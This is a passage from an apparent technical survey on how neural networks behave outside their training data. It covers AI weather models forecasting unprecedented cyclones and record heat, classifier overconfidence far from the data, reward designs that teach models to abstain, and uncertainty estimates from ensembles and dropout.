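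Small errors can also grow when a model is applied repeatedly to its own output. If each step doubles the error it receives and adds 0.0001, the bound that Rocha and colleagues derive allows a total error of about 105 after 20 steps. An exact step adds no error, so it can be repeated indefinitely without error accumulating.

Their main evidence is that networks extrapolate well when they can represent the target. A ReLU network trained on $|x|$ extrapolates with almost no error if the training range includes the bend at zero. The data must include every bend, so a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth will not produce the other 47. A general shortage of data or computing power does not easily explain this pattern, since the same kind of network succeeds on one target and fails on another.

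Rocha and colleagues state that their criterion is not a theorem. One part of it is certain, because a function made of finitely many straight pieces cannot follow $x^2$ forever. The rest adds little if "generalises" means agreeing with the true function at every distance. The criterion is then nearly true by definition, because a structurally equivalent model is one that agrees on every admissible input. By that standard, even the network trained on $|x|$ would fail in practice, since a slope of 1.001 instead of 1 gives an error of 1 at $x = 1{,}000$.

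Approximations sometimes generalise, if "generalises" means predicting well enough to be useful. Between 3 and 6, the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks. Rocha and colleagues also accept that a sigmoid network can stay close to a target that levels off, even if it has learned nothing about the region. The theorem of Nerem and colleagues guarantees a small relative error on every graph when the weights are only approximately right. This theorem does not meet Rocha and colleagues' conditions for a refutation, which require exact agreement on a target that is not piecewise linear, because its guarantee is approximate and shortest-path lengths are piecewise linear in the edge lengths.

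The network with sine and cosine inputs challenges the claim that only exact models extrapolate. It is a fitted approximation with an error of 0.3%, but the error will not grow however far an input is from the training data, because the sine and cosine map each new input to a familiar one. Rocha and colleagues propose that a prediction from a mixed system inherits the limits of every fitted part used to compute it. The rule fits this case because the fitted part never receives an unfamiliar input. The rest of a model can therefore be approximate as long as the step that handles distance is exact.

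They also argue that in the successful cases a person supplied the exact part. TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, is a partial exception. Aguilar and colleagues gave it values of the sine without any special inputs, and it continued the curve with an error of 8.9%, compared with 155.9% for the network trained from scratch. It had evidently acquired a tendency to continue waves. When they gave it values of the polynomial, it continued those as a sine too, and its error relative to the polynomial was 99.8%.

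## Forecasting unprecedented weather as a test of extrapolation

Weather forecasting is a good test of whether large networks can extrapolate, because anyone can inspect the training data. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a gridded reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), usually from 1979 onwards. Researchers can easily check whether a new event was hotter or windier than anything in the training years. They can also compare the networks with physics-based forecasts, which solve equations of atmospheric motion that still apply when weather breaks records. If a physics-based forecast predicts an event that a network misses, the event was predictable.

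An AI weather model receives the state of the atmosphere, $x(t)$, as values of wind, temperature, pressure and other variables on a global grid. It predicts the state several hours later,

$$x(t + \Delta t) = M(x(t)),$$

and then takes its own prediction as the next input. A forecast that starts from ordinary weather can therefore reach unfamiliar inputs along the way.

### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

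Researchers can make an event unprecedented for a network by removing all similar events from its training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example from 2019, in which Scher and Messori trained a network on the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. The network reproduced the system almost perfectly when trained on all of it, but did very poorly on any part they left out.

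In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a full-scale version with FourCastNet, a global AI weather model. They measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest sea-level pressure in hectopascals (hPa), with lower pressure meaning a stronger storm. They made five training sets from the ERA5 data for 1979–2015.

| Training set | Global snapshots left out |
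|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong cyclones | All with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Random removal | The same number, chosen at random from those without strong cyclones |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | All with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic cyclones | All with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

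The 988 hPa limit roughly corresponds to Category 3 in ERA5, so the second set contained only Category 1 and 2 cyclones. Sun and colleagues trained 25 networks, five on each set, from different random weights. They tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 that stayed below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5, for at least 12 hours. For each storm, they ran every network from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 5,100 forecasts per training set.

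One of the storms was Hurricane Lee (2023), whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours. The networks with full or randomly reduced training data predicted this about a day late, and in almost all their forecasts the pressure fell below 970 hPa. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and then slowly regained strength, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. These networks predicted a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5 one. Sun and colleagues call this false negative the worst type of error for critical decisions, and stress that the forecast gave no sign that it was wrong. Comparing the five separately trained networks would not have revealed the error, because they all made it.

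The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecast began a day before a cyclone reached 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would strengthen for about a day. The predicted strengthening then slowed sharply, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast began a day after the cyclone passed 988 hPa, so that the first input was already unfamiliar, these networks predicted that it would weaken. None of their forecasts reached the lowest pressures in ERA5. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

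Ordinary test scores would not have revealed the problem, because these networks were about as accurate as the others on global weather and on Category 1 and 2 cyclones. They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the networks trained on the full data. The smaller training set did not cause the problem, since the networks trained with randomly chosen data removed did well on the strong storms.

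The networks' training data also included pressures below 988 hPa, from many deep storms outside the tropics. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to a difference in physics between those storms and tropical cyclones. Heat from condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, and its strongest winds are near the centre. Storms at higher latitudes draw their energy from temperature contrasts and often combine low pressure with weak winds. An input can therefore be unfamiliar even if each of its values is common, because the combination is new.

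*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a different kind of model, StormGen, which generates possible rainfall over the life of a storm. Its developers withheld 96 of the most extreme storm windows from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and StormGen still produced many storms in the excluded range. However, they instructed StormGen to generate an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme. They also defined the excluded range by duration and peak intensity together, so a withheld storm did not have to exceed the training data on either one alone.

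### Learning from storms elsewhere

The networks trained without strong cyclones from one ocean basin forecast that basin's strong cyclones much better than those trained without strong cyclones from any basin. They predicted that every test storm in that basin would strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa. On 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong Pacific cyclones performed about as well as those trained on the full data. Sun and colleagues found this surprising, because the inputs implicitly contain a storm's location and a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

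A follow-up, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), names this kind of generalisation "translocation" and distinguishes it from extrapolation. A model extrapolates if it predicts an unprecedented storm from weaker storms in the same region, and translocates if it predicts the storm from equally strong or stronger ones elsewhere.

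*Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, examines the storm that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024. Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain, as much as it normally gets in a year and a half. In the ERA5 reanalysis, which averages over larger areas, the peak was 60 mm in 12 hours for a 100 by 100 km square around the city. The highest value for that square in the data used to train the AI models GraphCast and AIFS was 33 mm. Both models nevertheless predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast predicted more than 40 mm eight days ahead.

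The training data did include similar storms with as much rain or more elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. To find out whether GraphCast relied on them, Sun and colleagues trained it further on altered data in which similar storms outside the Dubai area never brought more than 30 mm in 12 hours. They left the Dubai data unchanged. GraphCast's forecast for the city dropped to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly and its global accuracy hardly changed. The forecast should not have dropped if GraphCast had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai.

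This is good evidence that GraphCast uses storms elsewhere, but weaker evidence that it cannot extrapolate. Capping the rainfall withholds examples of heavy rain, but it also teaches the model that storms of this type never bring more than 30 mm. A model capable of extrapolating from Dubai's own storms might still have learned that false rule. Removing the storms and retraining from scratch would be a cleaner test, but Sun and colleagues thought it would take too much computation for GraphCast.

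Translocation resembles the success of the network with sine and cosine inputs, which did well at distant points because those inputs made them look like familiar ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that translocation may work partly because GraphCast uses the same weights in different regions, so what it learns about a storm in one region also affects its predictions in others.

### A quarter of a million local records

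Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether AI models can predict local records in general. For each grid cell $s$ and calendar month $m$, they took the highest temperature in the ERA5 data for 1979–2017,

$$r_{s,m} = \max_{t \,\in\, \text{1979–2017},\; t \,\in\, m} x_{s,t},$$

and counted a heat record whenever a later value in that cell and month was higher. They defined cold and wind records in the same way. A value outside the training range of even one variable also puts the point outside the convex hull of the training data, so this is a stricter criterion than the one Balestriero and colleagues used.

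In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land outside Antarctica. With 244,450 grid cells and two values a day, roughly one value in 1,100 was a heat record. A model's overall test score would hardly change if it got all the heat records wrong.

Over all the data for 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, at most lead times (the time between a forecast's start and the moment it predicts). A third AI model, Pangu-Weather, did not. All three predicted wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than all three at nearly every lead time. The AI models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if the forecasts for each place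 had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues take this as strong evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation.

### An ideal forecast would also miss the records

The growing error does not by itself show a failure to extrapolate. The models in this comparison learned to minimise an average error, usually the squared error, for which the best prediction is the mean. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the mean is too low on average on the days that turned out to be extreme.

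Suppose that on many days the possible temperatures follow a normal distribution with mean 38 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and that the local record is 40 °C. An ideal forecaster predicts 38 °C every time and is right on average. Days above 40 °C average 41.05 °C, so on those days the forecast is on average 3.05 °C too low. The average error is 4.75 °C on days above 42 °C and 6.57 °C on days above 44 °C. A model that could never exceed the record and predicted 40 °C on all these days would be too low by 1.05, 2.75 and 4.57 °C. Both sets of errors grow by the same amounts, so the growth cannot show whether a model is unable to predict temperatures above the record.

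Selecting events by their outcome can favour models that predict too many extremes, so Zhang and colleagues also selected cases in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had the smaller errors. Selecting by outcome also doesn't explain why HRES did better on the same events. If each HRES forecast were a random draw from the forecast distribution in the example, the forecasts would also average 38 °C on the record days and would be just as far off on average.

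The choice of reference data explains more. Zhang and colleagues mostly followed the standard practice of scoring the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting data. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored every model against both references on a coarser grid. On the heat records in ERA5, GraphCast's typical error two days ahead was 1.4 °C against either reference, while HRES's was 2.3 °C against ERA5 but only 0.9 °C against its own starting data. On this grid, ERA5 had 7,754 heat records and the HRES data had 4,102, but only 2,548 were in both.

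The evidence on wind is firmer. HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on wind records that occurred, whichever reference Van Velthoven and colleagues used to select the records or measure the errors. However, they note that the AI models did better against ERA5 on wind records that both kinds of model had predicted.

### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Probabilistic weather models produce many possible forecasts, called ensemble members, so they can assign some probability to a record even when the average forecast is lower. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same data, but the results for heat so far do not support this.

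*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than ECMWF's ensemble, and WeatherGen scored 21% better. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, but only 9–17% were hotter than every forecast in WeatherNext 2's.

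A simple statistical correction to the ECMWF ensemble lowered its share of missed records to 9–16%, so its members had been too similar. The AI models still had better Brier scores. Results against ERA5 were mixed, but the AI models were again better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out a limit on extrapolation. They counted records relative to 1979–2017, but WeatherNext 2's training data ran through 2021, so it may have trained on some equally hot days in the same places.

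Van Velthoven and colleagues also looked at temperatures far beyond the records from 1979–2021. At a threshold two standard deviations of local variability above the heat record, WeatherNext 2's tail score two days ahead was 61% better than ECMWF's. But only 28 cases were that hot, and on those WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse by a related score. It scored better overall mainly because it gave fewer false alarms, while the ECMWF ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred.

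*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three probabilistic AI models with the ECMWF ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. The track score measures how much probability a forecast gives to the cyclone's actual position. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, had a better track score than the ECMWF ensemble for about 90% of the 41 cyclones from 2025 that enough ensemble members had predicted, and GenCast did for 78%.

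FGN and GenCast still predicted peak winds that were too weak, especially in the first days of a forecast, and ECMWF's predicted peaks were closer to the reference. The spread of the AI forecasts also did not match the actual uncertainty. But both models reproduced the tendency of winds to strengthen as pressure falls. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data.

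The good track scores are consistent with the FourCastNet experiment, in which networks that had never trained on a strong tropical cyclone also predicted the paths of Category 5 storms well. This is because a cyclone's path depends largely on winds in the surrounding atmosphere, which are not rare. Intensity is the harder test, and the probabilistic models' intensity forecasts are still biased.

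### Outside the training data or in its tail

These tests differ in how far they go beyond the training data.

| Test | What was new | What the training data contained |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet without strong cyclones | Any tropical cyclone below 988 hPa | Weaker cyclones, and deep storms outside the tropics |
| FourCastNet without one basin's strong cyclones | Strong cyclones in that basin | Strong cyclones in other basins |
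| Dubai's rainfall in 2024 | More than 33 mm in 12 hours there | Similar storms elsewhere with more rain |
| Local records for heat, cold and wind | Values beyond the record for that place and month | Often, similar values in other places or months |
| Tropical cyclones of 2021–2023 and 2025 | The particular storms | Many strong cyclones |

Only the first test is clearly outside the training data as a whole. A local record may not be, since a record temperature for March could be normal for July in the same place. The version of GraphCast that produced the 2020 forecasts had also trained on data through 2019, two years beyond the period that defined the records. The operational version was trained further on data for 2016–2021, which included the test year, so if it does badly on that year, the cause cannot be extrapolation alone.

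Models can also underestimate events that are merely rare. Sun and colleagues looked at storms similar to Dubai's and selected the five from 2020–2023 with the heaviest rain, about 90–100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts of these storms peaked at only 30–60 mm, even though its training data contained a similar storm with 126 mm.

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 journal articles that compared AI and physics-based forecasts of extreme weather. Only a handful dealt explicitly with record-breaking events, and in these the physics-based models generally performed better. Almost all of them tested models that predict a single outcome. The review did not include preprints, so it left out the more favourable October 2026 results for probabilistic models.

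### How straight lines can produce a ceiling

The simple ReLU networks described earlier continue in a straight line beyond their data, but FourCastNet's cyclones stopped strengthening near 980 hPa. The two patterns are compatible, because a weather forecast applies the network repeatedly. Suppose that a network has learned a straight-line rule for how a storm's central pressure $p$ changes over six hours:

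$$\text{change in } p = 0.1 \times (988 - p).$$

Under this rule, a storm at 1,000 hPa strengthens by 1.2 hPa in the first step and a little less in each later one, and never passes 988 hPa. A storm that starts at 970 hPa weakens by 1.8 hPa in the first step. The rule has no upper or lower limit, but repeating it moves every storm towards 988 hPa. The test storms behaved roughly this way, whether they started weaker or stronger than 988 hPa.

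The way the training set was built could have taught FourCastNet such a rule. Part of its training used two future time steps, so Sun and colleagues also removed the two snapshots before each one below 988 hPa. Every remaining cyclone near the limit therefore stayed above it for the next 12 hours. The networks may have learned that cyclones stop strengthening there. If so, the experiment exaggerates the difficulty of predicting a storm stronger than any in the historical record, because the real record still shows how the strongest known storms developed. This would also fit the results for single basins, because the training data still included cyclones falling below 988 hPa in other oceans.

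Smoothing may be another cause of the soft limit on local records, since models trained to minimise average error tend to lose small-scale detail at longer lead times. For the Dubai storm, FuXi predicted 44 mm one day ahead, well above the local training maximum of 33 mm, but only about 25 mm five days ahead. A ceiling set by the training maximum would be the same for both forecasts, and Sun and colleagues attribute much of the difference to smoothing. Repeating the removal experiment with a probabilistic model would help separate smoothing from a failure to extrapolate, because such a model does not learn to predict only an average.

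## How confident a classifier is far from its data

A wrong answer on an unfamiliar input does less harm if the network gives it low confidence. Two findings seem to conflict on whether it will. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 1 as an input moves outward in almost any direction. Kang and colleagues later found that predictions on unfamiliar images and text tend to move towards a constant, which for most classifiers means lower confidence.

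### A gap that grows with distance

Far enough along any ray from the origin, each logit of a ReLU network follows a straight line, so the gap between two logits does too. Suppose that a cat-and-dog classifier's gap is $0.5t$ in favour of "dog" at distance $t$. With two classes the confidence depends only on the gap:

$$p_{\text{dog}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.5t}}.$$

This gives 0.62 at distance 1 and 0.993 at distance 10, whatever the input at distance 10 shows.

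The theorem covers any number of classes. In the last region that the ray enters, the logits are $f(z) = Vz + a$, where the matrix $V$ has one row $v_k$ for each class. If no region's matrix has two identical rows, then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ with

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} = 1.$$

The proof starts from the fact that the ray eventually stays in one region. There the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, which grows at the rate $v_k \cdot x$. Let $k$ be the class with the highest rate. Its confidence is

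$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_j) \cdot x \,-\, (a_k - a_j)}},$$

and every term in the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows. The argument fails only if two classes tie for the highest rate. When the rows differ, this happens only for inputs on a thin slice of the space, hence "almost every".

If two rows were identical, the gap between their classes' scores would stay constant, and if those classes had the highest scores, the confidence would level off below 1. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this happening in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway.

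In *Know Your Limits* (2021), Ulmer and Cinà proved that a classifier's confidence goes to 1 even when only one input variable grows and the others stay fixed, provided that the variable affects every class's logit at a different rate. For example, a hospital record with a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms has one value that is 1,000 times too large.

### Why rescaling the logits does not help

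Temperature scaling is a common correction for overconfidence. It divides all the logits by a number $T$, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on held-out examples from the training distribution. The table shows the result of applying it to the cat-and-dog classifier.

| Distance | Logit gap | Confidence | With $T = 2$ | With $T = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
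| 20 | 10 | >0.999 | 0.993 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 50 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0.993 |

Dividing the logits by $T$ only moves each level of confidence $T$ times further out. With two classes, it also leaves the ranking of inputs by confidence unchanged, so a detector based on confidence has the same AUROC. Refusing to answer below some level of confidence fails for the same reason. A classifier that rejects everything below 0.99 still accepts every input on this ray beyond a distance of 9.2.

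Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave in the opposite way. Their logits are sums of bumps centred on the $N$ training examples $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} c_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}.$$

Far from every example all the bumps are close to zero, so all the logits are too, and the softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability near $1/K$. Hein and colleagues proved that every class probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest example satisfies

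$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\!\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right),$$

where $A$ is the largest total difference between two classes' coefficients. With two classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 10$, both probabilities lie between 0.49 and 0.51 at any distance above 2.5. The bumps have the same shape as the squared exponential kernel, which likewise brings a Gaussian process back to its prior. High confidence far from the data is therefore a property of ReLU networks and not of classifiers in general.

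### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues also tried to lower the confidence of ReLU networks through training. They filled half of each training batch with noise images, made by smoothing random or shuffled pixels, and added a loss that penalised high confidence on them. A stronger version, called ACET, first altered each noise image within set limits to make the network as confident as possible, then penalised that confidence.

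The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the AUROC for using confidence to distinguish each set from CIFAR-10 test images. With ten classes, confidence cannot go below 0.1.

| Images | Confidence, ordinary training | Confidence, ACET | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.948 | – | – |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.263 | 0.850 | 0.981 |
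| Objects from other classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.852 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 | 0.035 | 0.999 |

ACET solved the problem of high confidence on noise and greatly reduced it on house numbers, without raising test error (8.44%, against 8.87% with ordinary training). It did not help with CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10. A garden classifier trained this way should have low confidence on static from a broken camera, but might still have high confidence on a fox.

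ACET did not remove the effect the theorem describes, either. Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images by a growing factor until the CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1 after ordinary training and 45.3 after ACET.

### Drifting towards the best constant guess

The constant in Kang and colleagues' finding is close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with the usual log loss, this guess gives each class its frequency in the training set, which is 10% for every class in CIFAR-10.

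They scored how unusual a set of images was by using a linear classifier, with features from a fixed, pretrained network, to separate the set from the training images. The score is 0.5 if the classifier cannot distinguish the two sets and 1 if it separates them perfectly. They acknowledge that the score can mislead. For example, a set of only night photographs from the garden would score high, although the network may have learned to classify such photographs well.

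They attribute the drift to the weaker signals that unusual inputs produce in the later layers. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the constants added in the remaining layers produced nearly the best constant guess.

Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict both a number and its variance, and the predicted variance increased on unusual inputs. This fits a return to the best constant guess, which has a large variance. A general shrinking of outputs does not fit this result, though it would also make a classifier less confident, since small logits give nearly equal probabilities.

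The exceptions support the explanation. Digits altered to fool a classifier produced larger internal signals than ordinary digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant. In a network that estimated age from photographs of faces, blurring the photographs moved the predictions towards the constant, but adding specks of random noise moved them away from it, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A network can therefore give a definite answer for an unfamiliar input if the input contains a feature that the network responds to strongly.

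The constant prediction can also have high confidence. If 90% of the garden photographs show cats, the best constant guess is "cat" with a confidence of 0.9. A classifier that fell back on it completely would label a photograph of an airplane "cat" with the same confidence.

### When each finding holds

Hein and colleagues proved that confidence becomes arbitrarily high far enough out in almost every direction. Their theorem doesn't give a typical distance or an average confidence over the inputs that people actually collect. Kang and colleagues measured such an average, over photographs and text that never lie far out in any direction. The two findings are logically compatible, and the results for ordinary training in the table above fit both. Average confidence was lower on every unfamiliar set of real images than on the test images, as Kang and colleagues would expect. But it was still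 at least 0.76, compared with 0.1 for the best constant guess, and a search for bad cases raised it to 1.

The limit on pixel values explains part of the difference, and Hein and colleagues note that it keeps their theorem from applying directly to images. But the limit gives little protection against overconfidence. When they scaled up noise images and then clipped all pixel values to the permitted range, ordinary networks trained on four datasets still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting images. Natural photographs are a small part of the images that fit within the range, and the average tendency holds much better for them than for images designed to violate it.

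Rocha and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drift towards a constant. One is that softmax probabilities cannot grow without limit, but the logits still can, which pushes the confidence to 1. The other, that many networks rescale the signals between layers, is more convincing.

Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. If an input becomes ten times larger, the layer's values also become about ten times larger, and the division cancels the increase. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that infinitely wide networks without layer normalisation can produce arbitrarily large outputs after training on some datasets, and that a single normalised layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output within a fixed bound for every input.

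The effect helped networks trained to predict a structural property of small proteins generalise to larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variance on larger proteins, compared with 31% for networks without it, although both kinds of network did about equally well on small proteins.

But a bounded logit gap does not guarantee low confidence. If the gap in the cat-and-dog example levelled off at 5, the confidence would stay at 0.993 at all greater distances. The bound also depends on training, not just on the architecture. Ziomek and colleagues constructed a normalised network for which some choices of weights fit the training data perfectly and still give arbitrarily large outputs. Their theorem is about networks that predict a number with squared loss, so it does not directly cover a classifier's confidence.

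### Current image classifiers

A drop in confidence is useful only if it roughly matches the drop in accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error measures how far a classifier is from this ideal. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the absolute differences between each group's average confidence and its accuracy.

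*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image classifiers (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet and 97 altered or newly collected versions of it. On ordinary ImageNet images, the newer models were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had a calibration error of 0.094, mostly from underconfidence. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an error of 0.038.

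As Hekler and colleagues made the images worse with blur, snow and other corruptions, the older models became increasingly overconfident, while the calibration error of the newer ones fell. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in all the models, but the newer ones had been underconfident on the original images, so the rise brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. For example, if a model's accuracy drops from 86% to 60% on corrupted images and its average confidence drops from 77% to 61%, the gap narrows from 9 points to 1, even though confidence has fallen less than accuracy.

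The same arithmetic explains why temperature scaling can worsen calibration on corrupted images. If it raises the model's confidence by 9 points on both kinds of image, the model becomes perfectly calibrated on ordinary images and 10 points overconfident on corrupted ones. For EVA, temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 0.034 at the highest level of corruption.

The newer models' initial underconfidence does not carry over to every use. When Hekler and colleagues adapted older and newer models to photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the photographs, calibration error rose along with classification error in every model. They attribute the newer models' good results on ImageNet to how those models were trained, particularly pretraining on huge numbers of similar images.

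*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a comparable failure for large models pretrained on satellite images. One model had a calibration error of 0.400 under heavy cloud, and temperature scaling fitted on clear images did not reduce it (0.403). Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy, which fits the contrast between ReLU and RBF networks.

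### Choosing the default through the reward

If a network tends to fall back on the best constant guess, its designers can choose a loss for which that guess is a cautious one. Kang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 by allowing the system to abstain. A correct class earned a reward of 1, a wrong class −4 and abstaining 0. They trained a network to predict the reward of each option and chose the option with the highest prediction. Without seeing the image, the expected reward for naming any class is

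$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5,$$

so the best constant guess is to abstain. As they added noise to the images, the predicted rewards approached these values and the system abstained more often. An ordinary classifier had no reason to learn to abstain and almost never did. The two approaches earned similar rewards on familiar images, but across four datasets the one that predicted rewards did increasingly better as the images became more unusual.

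The penalty has to suit the class frequencies. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$, an answer with probability $p$ of being right is worth more than abstaining only if

$$p - \lambda(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}.$$

For $\lambda = 4$ the threshold is 0.8. In the garden where 90% of the animals are cats, the default would still be "cat", and the household would have to set the penalty above 9 to make abstaining the default.

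The approach also works for language models, although their default is different. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, finetuned the pretrained model Llama 2 7B on quiz questions. On questions beyond its knowledge, the model defaulted to answers that resembled those it had been trained to give to other such questions. When trained with rewards of 2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, it increasingly abstained on unfamiliar questions. When the reward for abstaining was also −3, it guessed. In a separate experiment, labelling the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know" taught the model to give that answer mainly to unfamiliar questions. Applying the same number of these labels to randomly chosen questions did not have this effect.

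In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 of that year's leading language models that the penalty for a wrong answer was up to 100 times the reward for a right one, and the models still almost never abstained. Training with the penalty worked better. On difficult mathematics problems, raising the penalty $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 cut a small model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%. The model then abstained on 34% of the problems, and the share it answered correctly fell from about 89% to 63%.

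With $\lambda = 20$, a model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on logic puzzles abstained from every puzzle, easy or hard. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, offer an explanation for this kind of collapse into constant abstention. Suppose "I don't know" earns a reward of $b$, a correct answer earns $r$ and a wrong answer earns nothing, and the model's answers are right with probability $p$ before this training begins. Answering then earns $pr$ on average, so training favours it if $pr > b$. In their runs, which included grade-school mathematics, no model that started with $pr > b$ collapsed. Some that started with $pr$ slightly below $b$ also avoided collapse, because their answers improved before they learned to always abstain.

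Adding $\lambda$ to each of Mohamadi and colleagues' rewards does not change which option is best. It gives $b = \lambda$ and $r = 1 + \lambda$, so the threshold is again $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is about 95% for $\lambda = 20$. If a model answers correctly less often than this at the start of training, it may learn to abstain on familiar questions as well as unfamiliar ones.

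## Whether estimates of epistemic uncertainty rise on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers cannot compute the exact posterior of a large network, as they can for a Gaussian process, so they use approximations that give several predictions for each input, or a distribution over predictions. They use the spread of these predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Whether this estimate rises on unfamiliar inputs depends on what makes the predictions differ.

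### Deep ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same examples, each with different random starting weights and a different ordering of the examples. For a new input, one averages the networks' class probabilities and computes the mutual information. The loss pushes the networks towards the same answers on the training data, but their answers to other inputs can still differ because of their different starting weights.

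In the garden example, the extra ReLU unit output zero on every garden photograph, so gradient descent left its coefficient $c$ at its starting value. Members of an ensemble would each start with a different $c$, so they would disagree about infrared photographs that activate the unit. But if training also shrinks unused weights, $c$ goes to zero in every member, and the disagreement disappears even though no member has trained on an infrared photograph.

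Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. People normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input through the network perhaps 30 times, and treat the outputs as an ensemble.

Suppose that dropout applies to the last hidden layer, switching off each unit with probability one half and doubling the signals of the others to compensate. If unit $i$ has signal $h_i$ and weight $w_i$, the variance of the output is

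$$\sum_i w_i^2 h_i^2.$$

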